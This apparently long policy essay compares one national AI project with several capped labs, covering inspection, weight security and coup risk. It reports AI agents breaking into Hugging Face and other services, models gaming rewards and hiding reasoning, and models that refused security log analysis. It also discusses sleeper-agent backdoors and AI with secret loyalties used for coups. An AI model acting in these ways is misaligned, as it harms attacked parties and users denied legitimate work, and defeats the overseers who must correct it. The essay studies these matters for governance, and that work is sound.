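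| Projects | Inspectors busy understanding them | Left for checking | Left per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 35 | 35 |
| 2 | 10 | 30 | 15 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| 8 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

One project leaves 35 inspectors at work, while four projects leave five each, or 20 in total. Comparing totals is fairer because the merged project has four times the compute of each separate one and probably far more experiments to check. The merged project would also inherit software from four companies, so it would probably take more than five people to understand. If it took 20, the gain from merging would disappear.

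A government could also close the gap by hiring. With 55 inspectors, a government overseeing four projects would have 35 left for checking. Britain's AI Security Institute says it is the best-funded public body of its kind, with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. That is at most £660,000 per technical employee, including all the institute's other costs, so 15 more inspectors might cost £10 million a year, which is little compared with the billions labs spend on compute. Finding the 15 people would be harder than paying them, because the labs want to hire them too.

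AI that does AI research could overwhelm overseers under either arrangement. Hastings-Woodhouse estimates that if such AI sped up development thirtyfold, overseers might need to spend at least thirty times as many hours on review. The 35 inspectors would then review about as much of the work as one did before. She recommends a hard limit on the speed-up, which a government could impose on four labs as well as on one.

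### What a regulator learns by comparing labs

A regulator with only one project to watch has nothing to compare it with. The economist Andrei Shleifer showed why that matters in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985). He imagined a regulator who sets prices for several similar local monopolies but doesn't know how cheaply each of them could operate. If the regulator simply covers a firm's costs, the firm has no reason to cut them. Shleifer's regulator bases each firm's price on the other firms' costs instead:

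p_i = the average of c_j over all firms j except i

p_i is the price that firm i may charge, and c_j is what firm j spends to produce one unit. The regulator also pays each firm a lump sum equal to the average that the other firms spent on becoming more efficient. Firm i's own cost doesn't affect its price, so it keeps whatever it saves. If the firms are alike, they all reach the efficient cost without the regulator having to work out what it is. The formula doesn't work with a single firm, because there are no other firms to average over.

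Comparing labs could similarly help with AI safety. Suppose a regulator asks four labs how often their models try to get around restrictions during testing. Three report 2 percent of runs and one reports 0.1 percent. The regulator would then know to inspect the fourth lab, which either has a method the others should copy or is testing badly. If a single national project reported 0.1 percent, the regulator could compare that figure only with the project's own older models or with whatever foreign labs publish.

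METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has already made such a comparison. For its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it their most capable internal models and much unpublished information. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Because the incidents came from several companies, they could not be blamed on one firm's poor practices.

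Shleifer warned that firms might collude, and that comparisons mislead when firms differ in ways the regulator can't see. AI adds a worse difficulty, because a firm's costs appear in its accounts but a safety incident enters the record only if someone reports it. A regulator who gave extra compute to labs with few incidents would discourage them from looking for incidents. Comparing labs therefore works best when inspectors run the same tests on every model themselves. Comparison still misses any fault that all the labs share, which is a real possibility when they build on the same designs and copy each other's methods.

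By the arithmetic above, a second project requires only five more inspectors and lets the regulator compare projects for the first time. The third and fourth would each require another five, and the regulator would probably learn less from them.

### When the state inspects itself

A state that runs the only project also has to inspect its own work. The United States tried something close to this with the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that took over the Manhattan Project's plants in 1947. The commission built nuclear weapons, and from 1954 it also had to both promote private nuclear power and license the reactors. In 1965 it shelved a study that found a reactor accident could be much worse than the commission had publicly estimated, and it released the papers only in 1973. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, giving reactor licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission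 and the weapons work to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

That reform separated the people who promoted private reactors from the people who regulated them. It did much less for the government's own bomb plants, which a state AI project would resemble more closely, because the Energy Department kept supervising their safety itself. In 1989 federal agents raided Rocky Flats, a plutonium plant near Denver, and the contractor that ran it later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. Congress had created an outside check, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, only in 1988. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the Energy Department must let the board in and answer its recommendations, but doesn't have to accept them.

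This history is a reason not to give one body both jobs. A government could avoid that with a single project, for instance by having the inspectors report to the legislature. It could also repeat the mistake with many labs, because a ministry that divided a quota among private companies and took credit for their successes would have much the same conflict of interest as the commission had with private reactors. But the conflict is stronger when the state owns the project, because bad news from the inspectors then embarrasses their own government.

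### Who could do the inspecting today?

The American body that tests frontier models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the Commerce Department. Members of the House wrote in the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) that Congress had set aside $10 million for it. The think tank IFP puts the center's operating budget at $15 million and estimates that the center needs at least $84 million a year to do the work the government has assigned it.

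Britain spends several times as much, although it has far fewer frontier developers. DSIT, the British science ministry, allotted its AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26. According to DSIT's annual report, the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

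At the British cost per technical employee, about $900,000, the American budget would pay for 11 to 17 inspectors. In the invented example, understanding two projects would occupy ten inspectors, so a team of 11 would have only one left to check anything. The current shortage of inspectors therefore does favour a single project, but it is caused by a small budget, which Congress could change much more easily than it could merge the labs.

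Besides CAISSI's money problems, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report to it informally. The administration also planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to an account from The Information cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics told AP that politicians might soften the findings, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. If the White House also controlled a single national project, the testers and the developers they tested would answer to the same office.

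The companies also have a lot of control over outside checks. AP notes that labs can limit what independent evaluators see and can stop using them. The Federation of American Scientists objects in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that all safety claims about AI still rest on tests by the companies or by testers they pick. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an article on the planned US-China incident channel, Lee and Hedlin (2026) write that no federal law specifically requires American labs to report safety incidents. They want an industry body or a government agency to choose and pay the auditors.

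China's government has broad power over technology companies, but Lee and Hedlin write that several ministries and agencies share oversight, with no specialised centre like CAISSI. Some of these agencies lack technical skill, and many people who have it work at private research institutes that can't demand access to a company's models. Officials have visited Chinese labs to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. Merging the labs wouldn't give the agencies the skills they lack, though it might bring the experts under the state's authority.

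### What the Hugging Face investigators could see

The aftermath of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best recent evidence of how much a private lab will show outsiders. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week after the first bad behaviour to discover that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI had every record it needed and still found out late, so having a single set of records may not make a project easy to supervise.

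OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They say that, apart from the removals they note, OpenAI removed no information important to their conclusions. So OpenAI had some power to cut the text, and readers have to trust the investigators' judgment that the cuts did no harm.

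METR had asked for much more in July. It thought investigators should be able to run the models themselves and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. It also suggested retraining models without parts of the data to see which parts caused the behaviour. METR thought a full investigation might take weeks or months. A reader commenting on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates air crashes.

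Still, OpenAI let outside investigators in, and they published their findings six weeks after the attack. OpenAI had reasons to allow this that a state project might not have. The victim was an independent company, customers and rivals were watching, and the government hadn't classified anything. A state project whose agents did the same thing could declare the episode secret and might order the victim to keep quiet. But a government can compel its own project to admit inspectors, whereas OpenAI's consent was voluntary and it could refuse next time. A law giving investigators a right of entry to private labs would remove the state project's advantage.

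### Seven safeguards for a state project

Hastings-Woodhouse makes the most detailed attempt to design oversight for a single project. She takes no position on whether the American government should centralise AGI development and asks only how to make it less dangerous. She drew up seven safety features using semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and looked for precedents in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and car manufacturing. No AI project has tried the whole set, so it remains an untested proposal.

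| Feature | What it would do | What would hold the project to it |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Staff report dangerous abilities at set times and when compute grows by a set amount; dissenters can object anonymously | Internal rules; whistleblowers would need stronger laws |
| Pause protocols | Any worried employee can halt a run; longer halts need more senior approval | Internal rules, backed by the board |
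| Board oversight | Technical experts approve or forbid larger training runs and risky internal uses | An act of Congress |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team tests the safety measures; another estimates the chance of catastrophe | Existing audit laws in part; otherwise internal rules |
| Geopolitics division | Tracks rivals' progress and plans for crises | The government's own choice |
| Verification project | Develops ways to check an international agreement | The government's own choice |
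| Automated research plan | Limits how much authority and speed AI researchers may have | Board approval |

Most of these safeguards depend on the project's goodwill, or on the government's, unless Congress creates the board and gives it binding powers. The board would vote before training starts, after the first stage of training, before staff use the model internally, and whenever someone wants to give the model new permissions. Each time, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe enough. Going ahead would take more than a simple majority. Without binding powers, the board would be like the nuclear weapons safety board, whose advice the Energy Department can refuse.

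Existing law provides some oversight. Inspectors general, the auditors inside federal agencies, can already demand documents and investigate serious dangers to public health or safety. The Secretary of Defense has to send their findings to Congress twice a year, and most of that material becomes public within 60 days. But the government can withhold anything that would threaten national security, which could be nearly everything of interest in a secret AI project. Hastings-Woodhouse also doubts that these auditors know enough about AI, and suggests a special inspector general for the project.

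Staffing the board would be difficult too. She suggests recruiting from CAISI and from independent groups such as METR and Redwood, since the project may already have hired many or most of the labs' employees. Those groups have few experts to draw from, and recruiting them would leave fewer outside the board to question it.

Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet write a full safety case for a model much more advanced than today's, so a project that followed her rules strictly would probably have to pause. That would be the hardest test of the rules, because a government racing China might lower the standard instead. A strong board might prevent that, but a president who disliked the result could ask Congress to change the law.

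Few of these features require a single project. Congress could give the same board power over the largest runs of four private labs. The board would have more to read, but it could compare four safety cases.

### Would a treaty partner find one project easier to check?

A foreign government that has signed a compute treaty has reasons to prefer that its partner declare a single project. If a country may do frontier training in only one organisation, any frontier run elsewhere breaks the agreement, and the foreign government needn't work out which licensed lab the run belongs to or how much of that lab's share remains. Its inspectors would also have fewer projects to understand, which matters because they probably have fewer people and worse access than the home country's inspectors.

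The gain is limited because inspectors would also have to look outside the project. Most of the world's AI compute is outside the five best-resourced developers, and a hidden training run could use any of it. Under the MIRI draft, the partner would have to monitor every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, whoever owned it, and merging the labs wouldn't change how many of those clusters there are.

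Inspecting a data centre doesn't help much either. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a forbidden computation leaves no physical trace to distinguish it from a permitted one. She wants a national laboratory to develop better methods, including controls built into the chips. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, have described chips that need a licence to run and chips that refuse to join large clusters, though they expect such controls to take several years. Proponents of a more flexible version think they could have a prototype after about 18 months of concentrated work. If the chips enforced the limit, the number of projects using them would matter much less to the partner.

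Rivals have cooperated on verification before. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists jointly tested seismic methods for checking the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, 14 years after their governments agreed to it. The verification team could work outside the core AI project under lighter security rules, and Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that other countries could join it.

Secrecy could undo the gain from having one project. Private labs leave a public trail because they sell their models, their researchers change jobs and talk, and those that list on a stock exchange have to disclose their spending, as Z.ai and MiniMax did. A foreign government can follow this trail without sending inspectors. A state project could close off most of these sources, particularly if the armed forces were involved. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a vast secret weapons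 programme, much of it through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Much of what the West knew about the programme came from defectors. This is an extreme case, since the treaty had no inspectors, but it shows how well a state can hide work that only its own employees do.

A partner country also loses help in detecting violations when the state runs the project. With private labs, the home government has its own reasons to catch a company that exceeds its share, and the partner's inspectors can use what that government finds. When the state owns the lab, the only domestic authority that could catch a violation is the one the partner suspects. Declaring the project's existence is therefore a small concession compared with letting inspectors see its compute records and talk to its staff. Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends that if the project stops for safety reasons, the United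 States should tell China and, ideally, give it evidence it can verify, which would be hard for a government that had built the project in secret.

### Protecting the weights

A cap makes model weights more tempting to steal, so protecting them matters more. RAND researchers set out a scale for protection in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). It has five security levels, which differ in the strongest attacker they should stop:

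- Level 1: amateurs
- Level 2: professionals making opportunistic attempts
- Level 3: criminal syndicates and insiders
- Level 4: routine operations by leading state cyber agencies
- Level 5: top-priority operations by the most capable states

Hastings-Woodhouse cites the same RAND study for the finding that companies may be unable to keep out determined states without government help. This is a strong argument for close government involvement but a weaker one for merging the labs, because a government could protect several labs, or refuse compute to any lab whose security falls below a given level. Forethought makes a similar point about security standards, which it thinks companies would pay to meet because so much money is at stake. A quota would strengthen the threat of refusal, since a lab without compute can't train anything.

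One project gives attackers fewer systems to try. Suppose thieves have a 10 percent chance each year of stealing the weights from each of four labs, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^4, or 34 percent. A merged project would be less likely to lose its weights as long as its own risk stayed below 34 percent. If state guards cut that risk to 5 percent and heavier attacks then quadrupled it, the result would still be 20 percent.

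But a model from any one of the four labs is worth less to a thief. Someone who steals the merged project's best model also gets its lead over the small labs, about 15 months in the earlier example. The country has then probably lost its whole lead, whereas a country that loses one of four models still has three others that the thief hasn't seen.

Forethought adds that some weak points increase with the number of projects and others with their size. Every project needs its own security system, but every employee and building is also a possible way in, so a merged project that grew larger than the old labs combined could be more exposed than they were. A cap would keep the project from adding compute but not from hiring, and a government in a hurry might well hire more people because it couldn't buy more chips.

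Putting everything in one place creates risks besides theft. A fire, power failure or act of sabotage could stop all of a merged project's frontier training, but at one of four separate labs it would leave the other three working. Managers could keep copies of the weights at a second site and spread the training over several buildings, but every copy gives guards another place to protect.

Much of this protection guards against outsiders, but the threat at OpenAI came from inside. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. A merged project would run its agents on most of the country's frontier compute, leaving no separate lab with systems the agents hadn't touched. It would need people to monitor its own models as closely as it watched for spies.

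Some of the people overseeing a project should come from outside it, and high security makes that harder. Level 5 security would restrict who could enter, what they could read and who they could discuss it with. The Hugging Face investigators had six days on site, while a full American security clearance usually takes months. A government that wanted strong protection and independent investigators would have to clear them before an incident.

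## Which checks are lost when rival labs disappear?

Besides inspectors, a lab faces competitors who look for its faults, customers who can take their money elsewhere, and researchers who can leave for another lab. Competition also limits what it can charge, and a government that buys from several labs can do without any one of them. All of these checks need at least two labs, so a merger would weaken them however good the inspectors were. Some of them work much less well today than defenders of competition suppose.

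### Who exposed the failures of 2026?

Rival labs are well placed to catch each other's mistakes. Their engineers know what a badly trained model looks like, they can test any product a competitor sells, and they gain customers when the competitor looks careless.

The record of 2026 gives this check little support. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists ten events between 21 July and 23 October. They sort as follows by who made each one public:

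| Who made it public | Events | Which |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | 6 | Three by Anthropic, two by OpenAI, one by Meta |
| The victim, before the developer | 1 | Hugging Face |
| The developer, after a newspaper's inquiry | 1 | Google |
| An outside evaluator | 1 | Transluce, on attempts to hack a Canadian government site |
| A head of government | 1 | Australia's prime minister, on a breach by an OpenAI agent |
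| A competing frontier lab | 0 | |

No competitor revealed any of the ten events, but a news agency chose them, so they aren't a fair sample of everything that went wrong. Developers announced six of them, one of which was a delayed product launch rather than an incident. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the Australian breach.

Companies that were attacked helped make the incident public. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible. Hugging Face didn't yet know whose agents had attacked it, according to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that another company, Modal Labs, then said OpenAI's agent had entered its systems too. OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into accounts on four services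 but didn't name the services.

Earlier accounts had mentioned one or two agents, but METR's outside review found that roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The evaluators could do this only because OpenAI let them in, and rivalry makes labs warier of giving such access. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that companies worry about evaluators taking their secrets to competitors. In the pilot it describes, the evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a summary, which OpenAI could redact. A single project would have no domestic competitor to fear, but it would surely have other reasons for secrecy.

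Insiders also spoke up in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources. According to Daily Sabah's summary of the report, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, they described models that learn to game their training rewards and increasingly conceal their reasoning. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. The account rests on people familiar with internal discussions, and outsiders can't check it.

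Competitors probably stayed quiet because most of these failures happened during training or internal tests, which rivals can't see. Several labs also had the same fault. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the testing company Irregular confirmed that breaches by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google were all part of one issue in its tests, and said it had told the developers in late July. Anthropic went public on 30 July and Meta on 5 August. Google confirmed its case on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked, although its three rivals had already admitted theirs.

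The episode does show a less obvious benefit of having several labs. The public learned of the problem from the most forthcoming company, and reporters then knew what to ask the others. If one project had run all the tests, disclosure would have depended on one set of managers. They might have behaved like Anthropic or like Google, and nobody outside would have had a reason to ask.

### Customers, prices and access

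Customers don't have to accept a lab's decisions if they can switch to a rival. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the break-in with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because the records were full of real attack commands. So they downloaded GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. Hugging Face says the model got through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.

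An American merger wouldn't have removed that option, because the alternative was a foreign model. But a government strict enough to enforce a compute quota might also restrict foreign models. Unfortunately, customers who can switch models to avoid a clumsy safety filter can also do so to avoid a sensible one.

A simple textbook model gives a rough idea of what a merger would do to prices. Suppose labs have 100 units of compute in total, customers will pay 100 − q per unit when the labs sell q units, and each unit kept for research is worth 20 to the lab that keeps it. If n equal labs each decide how much to sell, knowing that extra sales lower the price, their total sales are

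q = (100 − 20) × n / (n + 1)

| Labs | Units sold to customers | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 53 | 47 |
| 4 | 64 | 36 |
| 8 | 71 | 29 |

Merging four labs into one would cut the service available to customers by more than a third. Most of the harm comes from losing the last rival, and having eight labs instead of four makes little difference.

But racing labs want compute for research more than a lone project does. If the race raised the value of a unit of research compute from 20 to 50, four labs would sell only 40 units at a price of 60, the same as the single project. A merger would therefore hurt customers most in a calm market. In an intense race, customers would already be paying monopoly prices because the labs would be keeping more compute for research.

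A state project needn't maximise profit, so the model fits it less well. It could sell cheaply as a public service, or refuse to sell on national security grounds. Either way it would choose its customers, and a newspaper or opposition party that lost access would have no other domestic supplier. Forethought argues that competition also discourages labs from building systems that quietly favour their makers. That works only if customers can spot the bias, which may be hard.

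Competition also doesn't give the public access to models that the labs decide not to release. According to Daily Sabah, insiders are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If all five leading labs did that, the public would be about as badly off as under one project, although five groups would have the best systems instead of one.

### Researchers who can leave

A lab's researchers know its faults better than its rivals do. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024, said publicly that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. Because he had a rival lab to join, he could criticise OpenAI and continue the same research.

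Employees can influence a lab more by threatening to leave than by leaving. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman returned within days. The employees had prevailed over the only body with the formal power to remove him, so this check doesn't always favour caution.

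If all the labs merged, a researcher who resigned would have to leave frontier AI or leave the country. Researchers who wanted to start a new lab, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI, would need a share of the quota. If the work were classified, a former employee couldn't legally describe what was wrong with it. Staff could still talk to reporters, but with only one possible employer, they would have more to lose if their managers found out.

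### A government with several suppliers

A government that buys AI from several labs can drop one whose models fail or whose owners demand too much. It can also use one lab's model to look for tampering in another's. If there were only a single private project, the government would have to accept the project's terms or take it over.

Having several suppliers does less to protect citizens from the government. In 2006 a lawyer for the former head of Qwest, an American telephone company, said that the firm had refused to give the National Security Agency its customers' call records without legal authority. Newspapers reported that larger carriers had complied, so Qwest's refusal protected only its own customers. A lab whose compute came from the government would also find it harder to refuse than a telephone company did.

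### How a small group could take power

The most serious argument against a single project is that someone could use it to overthrow the government. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Two of them also wrote Forethought's comparison of one project with several.

People who seize power usually need help. Soldiers must obey them and officials must keep the state running. When hardliners tried to depose Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could make such helpers unnecessary, and they identify three dangers:

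- *AI that replaces people.* A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Nobody would be left to refuse an illegal order or warn the public.
- *Secret loyalties.* The head of an AI project could build systems that appear to serve everyone but really serve him. They might pass the army's security tests and act on his behalf only after the army had deployed them.
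- *Exclusive access.* A few people could keep the best systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, plan strategy, persuade the public and hack into other people's machines.

These dangers reinforce each other. Suppose AI takes over most of a project's research, and its models quickly become much better than anyone else's. The project's leaders limit access to themselves, citing security. They can then have millions of AI workers plan for them, with no human staff to object, and have each generation of models build the same hidden loyalty into the next. They wouldn't need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

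Hidden loyalty is the part of the argument closest to what researchers have tested. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove the behaviour. But the researchers had planted it and knew what to look for, and a trigger in a prompt is far simpler than lasting loyalty to a person. The rest of the argument relies on a forecast that AI will be able to do the work of officers, officials and weapons designers.

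Forethought's comparison describes weaker sales pressure and outside scrutiny under a single project. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think a single project also raises the risk of a coup, because nobody else in the country would have comparable systems to resist with. They advise governments to avoid centralising AI development unless they need to in order to reduce other risks, and to design any central project so that nobody could use it for a coup. They also want armies to buy AI from more than one supplier.

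More labs also means more people who could attempt a coup. Suppose the leaders of any project have a 2 percent chance of trying, and an attempt from inside a single project succeeds half the time. The risk of a successful coup is then 1 percent. With four independent labs, the chance that someone tries is nearly 8 percent, so the total risk falls only if rivals cut an attempt's chance of success from 50 percent to below about 13 percent. I think they probably would while the labs stay close in ability, because three other groups would have the means and motive to resist. If one lab gets far ahead, its rivals can't do much to stop it, and the country has four possible sources of a coup with little extra protection.

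A single project might also face stricter vetting than a private company, which would lower the 2 percent. But a head of state who already commands the army and the project wouldn't have to pass any vetting.

### Why a cap makes the loss last

A monopoly that overcharges or behaves badly usually attracts newcomers, but the cost of frontier training already keeps most of them out. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no start-up, academic group or open-source group could raise the hundreds of billions of dollars he expected the largest runs to cost by 2030. Newcomers with rich backers have still entered the field. Elon Musk founded xAI, now SpaceXAI, in 2023, and by the end of 2025 it was among the five best-resourced developers.

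Under a tight quota, such as the small one in the first example, dozens of companies could afford enough chips to match the project that held it, but the law would stop them.

Better algorithms wouldn't let a newcomer catch up while the cap lasts. Suppose a newcomer could freely use 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would allow outside monitored sites. It could perform about 5 × 10^23 operations a year. If the holder of a 10^27-operation quota spent a tenth of it on its biggest run, that run would use 200 times as much compute as the newcomer has in a year. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, the newcomer would need almost five years to match the model the holder trained today. If it cuts it sixfold, the newcomer would need about three. The holder benefits from the same algorithms, so the newcomer would stay three to five years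 behind. Without a cap, it could close the gap by buying chips.

The newcomer could still have good ideas, since about half of the innovations that Barnett studied needed no more than eight H100s. But it would have only one possible buyer, which could offer a low price or copy what the newcomer published.

Officials could move part of the quota to a new lab, and reserving some compute for newcomers would make that easier. But each time they considered it, they would be comparing a project with a long record to one with none. The existing project would also have a strong interest in keeping the cap, even if the dangers that justified it faded, because the cap would protect it from competition.

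A divided quota has a milder version of this problem. Four labs that share the whole allowance would have a common interest in keeping out a fifth. But they could still expose and outbid each other, and if one failed, the government could give its share to a new lab.

### Can law do the work of rivals?

Supporters of a single project have three good replies. The first is that power is already concentrated, so a merger would change less than critics claim. A handful of people run the leading American labs, and the 2026 record suggests that they rarely expose each other. If one lab soon pulls far ahead, the country will have something like a single project anyway, but without a charter or public control.

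That last possibility weakens the case for dividing the quota, but a government that divides it can prevent this because it decides how much compute the leader gets. Even silent rivals are useful. They can offer jobs to people who resign, and their models can serve customers or the government if the leader's can't be trusted.

Another reply is that private owners answer to no electorate. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that a government-led project is more desirable because the first project to build AGI could become so powerful that it was effectively a world government. Companies designed their governance to run businesses, and a chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. Even if the board kept control, power would belong to the largest shareholders. Democracy is the best method people have tried for controlling political power.

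The same note weakens this reply. It says that a private company is the developer least likely to become a world government, because the company's own government starts with far more force and can monitor or seize it. Nothing comparable restrains a government-led project. So the reply justifies public control of AI labs, which is possible with four labs as well as with one.

Forethought proposes that several democracies share a project, so that if one government turns authoritarian the others can resist. The governments would check one another, which would make up for some of the lost rivalry between labs. But if the coalition included the whole chip supply chain, fewer countries outside it could restrain it. Democratic voters are not a perfect safeguard either. In a 24-country survey cited in Forethought's note, 31 percent of people in the countries most likely to join said that rule by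 a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern.

The strongest reply is that laws, courts and a legislature can bind a public project. A statute can require a board's consent before a large training run, and a judge can order the project to comply. Private labs can more easily break their own promises, as Anthropic did when it abandoned its pledge to pause.

Such laws work only if someone outside the project learns of a violation. From 1978, American law required the government to get a court's approval before wiretapping people in the United States for foreign intelligence. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some international calls without that approval. The public didn't learn of the programme until The New York Times reported it in December 2005. In 2007 an appeals court dismissed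 a challenge because the plaintiffs, who included journalists and lawyers, couldn't prove that the agency had listened to them. The next year Congress loosened the law and protected telephone companies that had helped the agency from lawsuits.

The law, the courts and the legislature were working in those years, but none of them stopped the wiretapping programme while it was secret. A secret AI project would be hard to stop for the same reason, and it would involve fewer people who might tell a newspaper. Competing labs wouldn't have uncovered the wiretapping, but they would leave more people outside the project who could recognise a fault in an AI system and say so without breaking the law.

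A government that regretted a merger would face few technical obstacles to reversing it quickly. It could copy the project's weights to several new labs almost for free and divide the quota by decree. But the people who controlled the project would have to give the order, and they would lose the most from it.

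## What happened when states chose between one laboratory and several?

No government has divided a compute quota, but governments have divided other scarce resources, including bomb material, physicists, rocket budgets and vaccine supplies. These cases are hard to interpret because a state that picks one arrangement never finds out how the other would have gone.

### One command, several methods

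The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, pursued several methods at once, even after General Leslie Groves became its single commander in September 1942. Two materials seemed suitable for a bomb: uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, and plutonium, which has to be made in a reactor. In the spring of 1942 scientists had three ways of separating uranium-235 and two kinds of reactor for making plutonium, and they didn't know which would work. James Conant, a chemist who helped run the programme from Washington, argued against choosing early because the managers might unknowingly pick a slow method. By the end of the year the managers had dropped one uranium method, the centrifuge, and kept one type of reactor only as a backup. They built enormous factories for the rest, and in 1944 they added another uranium method.

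The Atomic Energy Commission's official history gives the spending up to the end of 1945:

| Part of the project | Cost ($ million) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium: gaseous diffusion | 512 | 27% |
| Uranium: electromagnetic separation | 478 | 25% |
| Uranium: thermal diffusion | 16 | 1% |
| Plutonium: reactors and processing at Hanford | 390 | 21% |
| Los Alamos, which designed the bombs | 74 | 4% |
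| Everything else | 420 | 22% |

The Manhattan Project's uranium factories cost about $1 billion, more than two and a half times as much as its plutonium works. Most of the project's budget went to these parallel methods of producing bomb material, while the laboratory that designed both bombs received 4 percent.

The redundancy proved useful. No single uranium plant could enrich enough material in time, so in 1945 the engineers fed the output of one into the next. In 1944 physicists at Los Alamos discovered that plutonium from a reactor would go off too early in a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of material into another. They already had a team working on implosion, which squeezes a ball of plutonium with explosives, and that August they reorganised the laboratory around it. The United States dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima and the plutonium bomb on Nagasaki. The National Academies'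 *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) calls this parallel work on two designs the original nuclear weapon design competition.

A merged AI project could try several approaches at once, but under a fixed quota each approach would take compute from the others. Groves could pursue several methods on the Manhattan Project by spending more, because the government let him have almost anything he asked for. The managers of a single project also decide alone which methods to drop. Groves's colleagues rejected the centrifuge, which later became the standard way to enrich uranium, though it probably wouldn't have been ready before the war ended.

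### The dispute over a second weapons laboratory

For seven years after the war, Los Alamos designed all of America's nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and in January 1950 President Truman ordered work to continue on a hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusion. The physicist Edward Teller, who had wanted such a bomb since the war, thought Los Alamos was moving too slowly. Its director, Norris Bradbury, had given priority to improving fission bombs. *Norris Bradbury and Edward Teller* (Meade, 2018) traces their quarrel to 1946, when Teller told *Time* that the situation at the laboratory was "catastrophic".

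In 1951 Teller offered to stay at Los Alamos if he could run a separate hydrogen-bomb division. Bradbury told the Atomic Energy Commission that most of his scientists would rather Teller stay in Chicago, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Fourteen*. Teller left and later wrote that he couldn't "decently argue for a second laboratory while staying at Los Alamos".

His allies had better reasons than a personal feud for wanting a second laboratory. The Air Force wanted very large bombs, while the Army and Navy wanted small ones for the battlefield, and Los Alamos had to serve them all. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Lawrence in the Cold War*, its staff was working overtime, and supporters thought a second laboratory would both relieve it and spur it on. They also feared the Soviet Union. As acting defence secretary, Foster argued in a memorandum, *Intensification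 of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, that the United States had to assume the Russians might be as far along as it was. Organising the people and facilities for a bigger effort would take a long time, so he wanted to start before anyone knew whether the current design would work.

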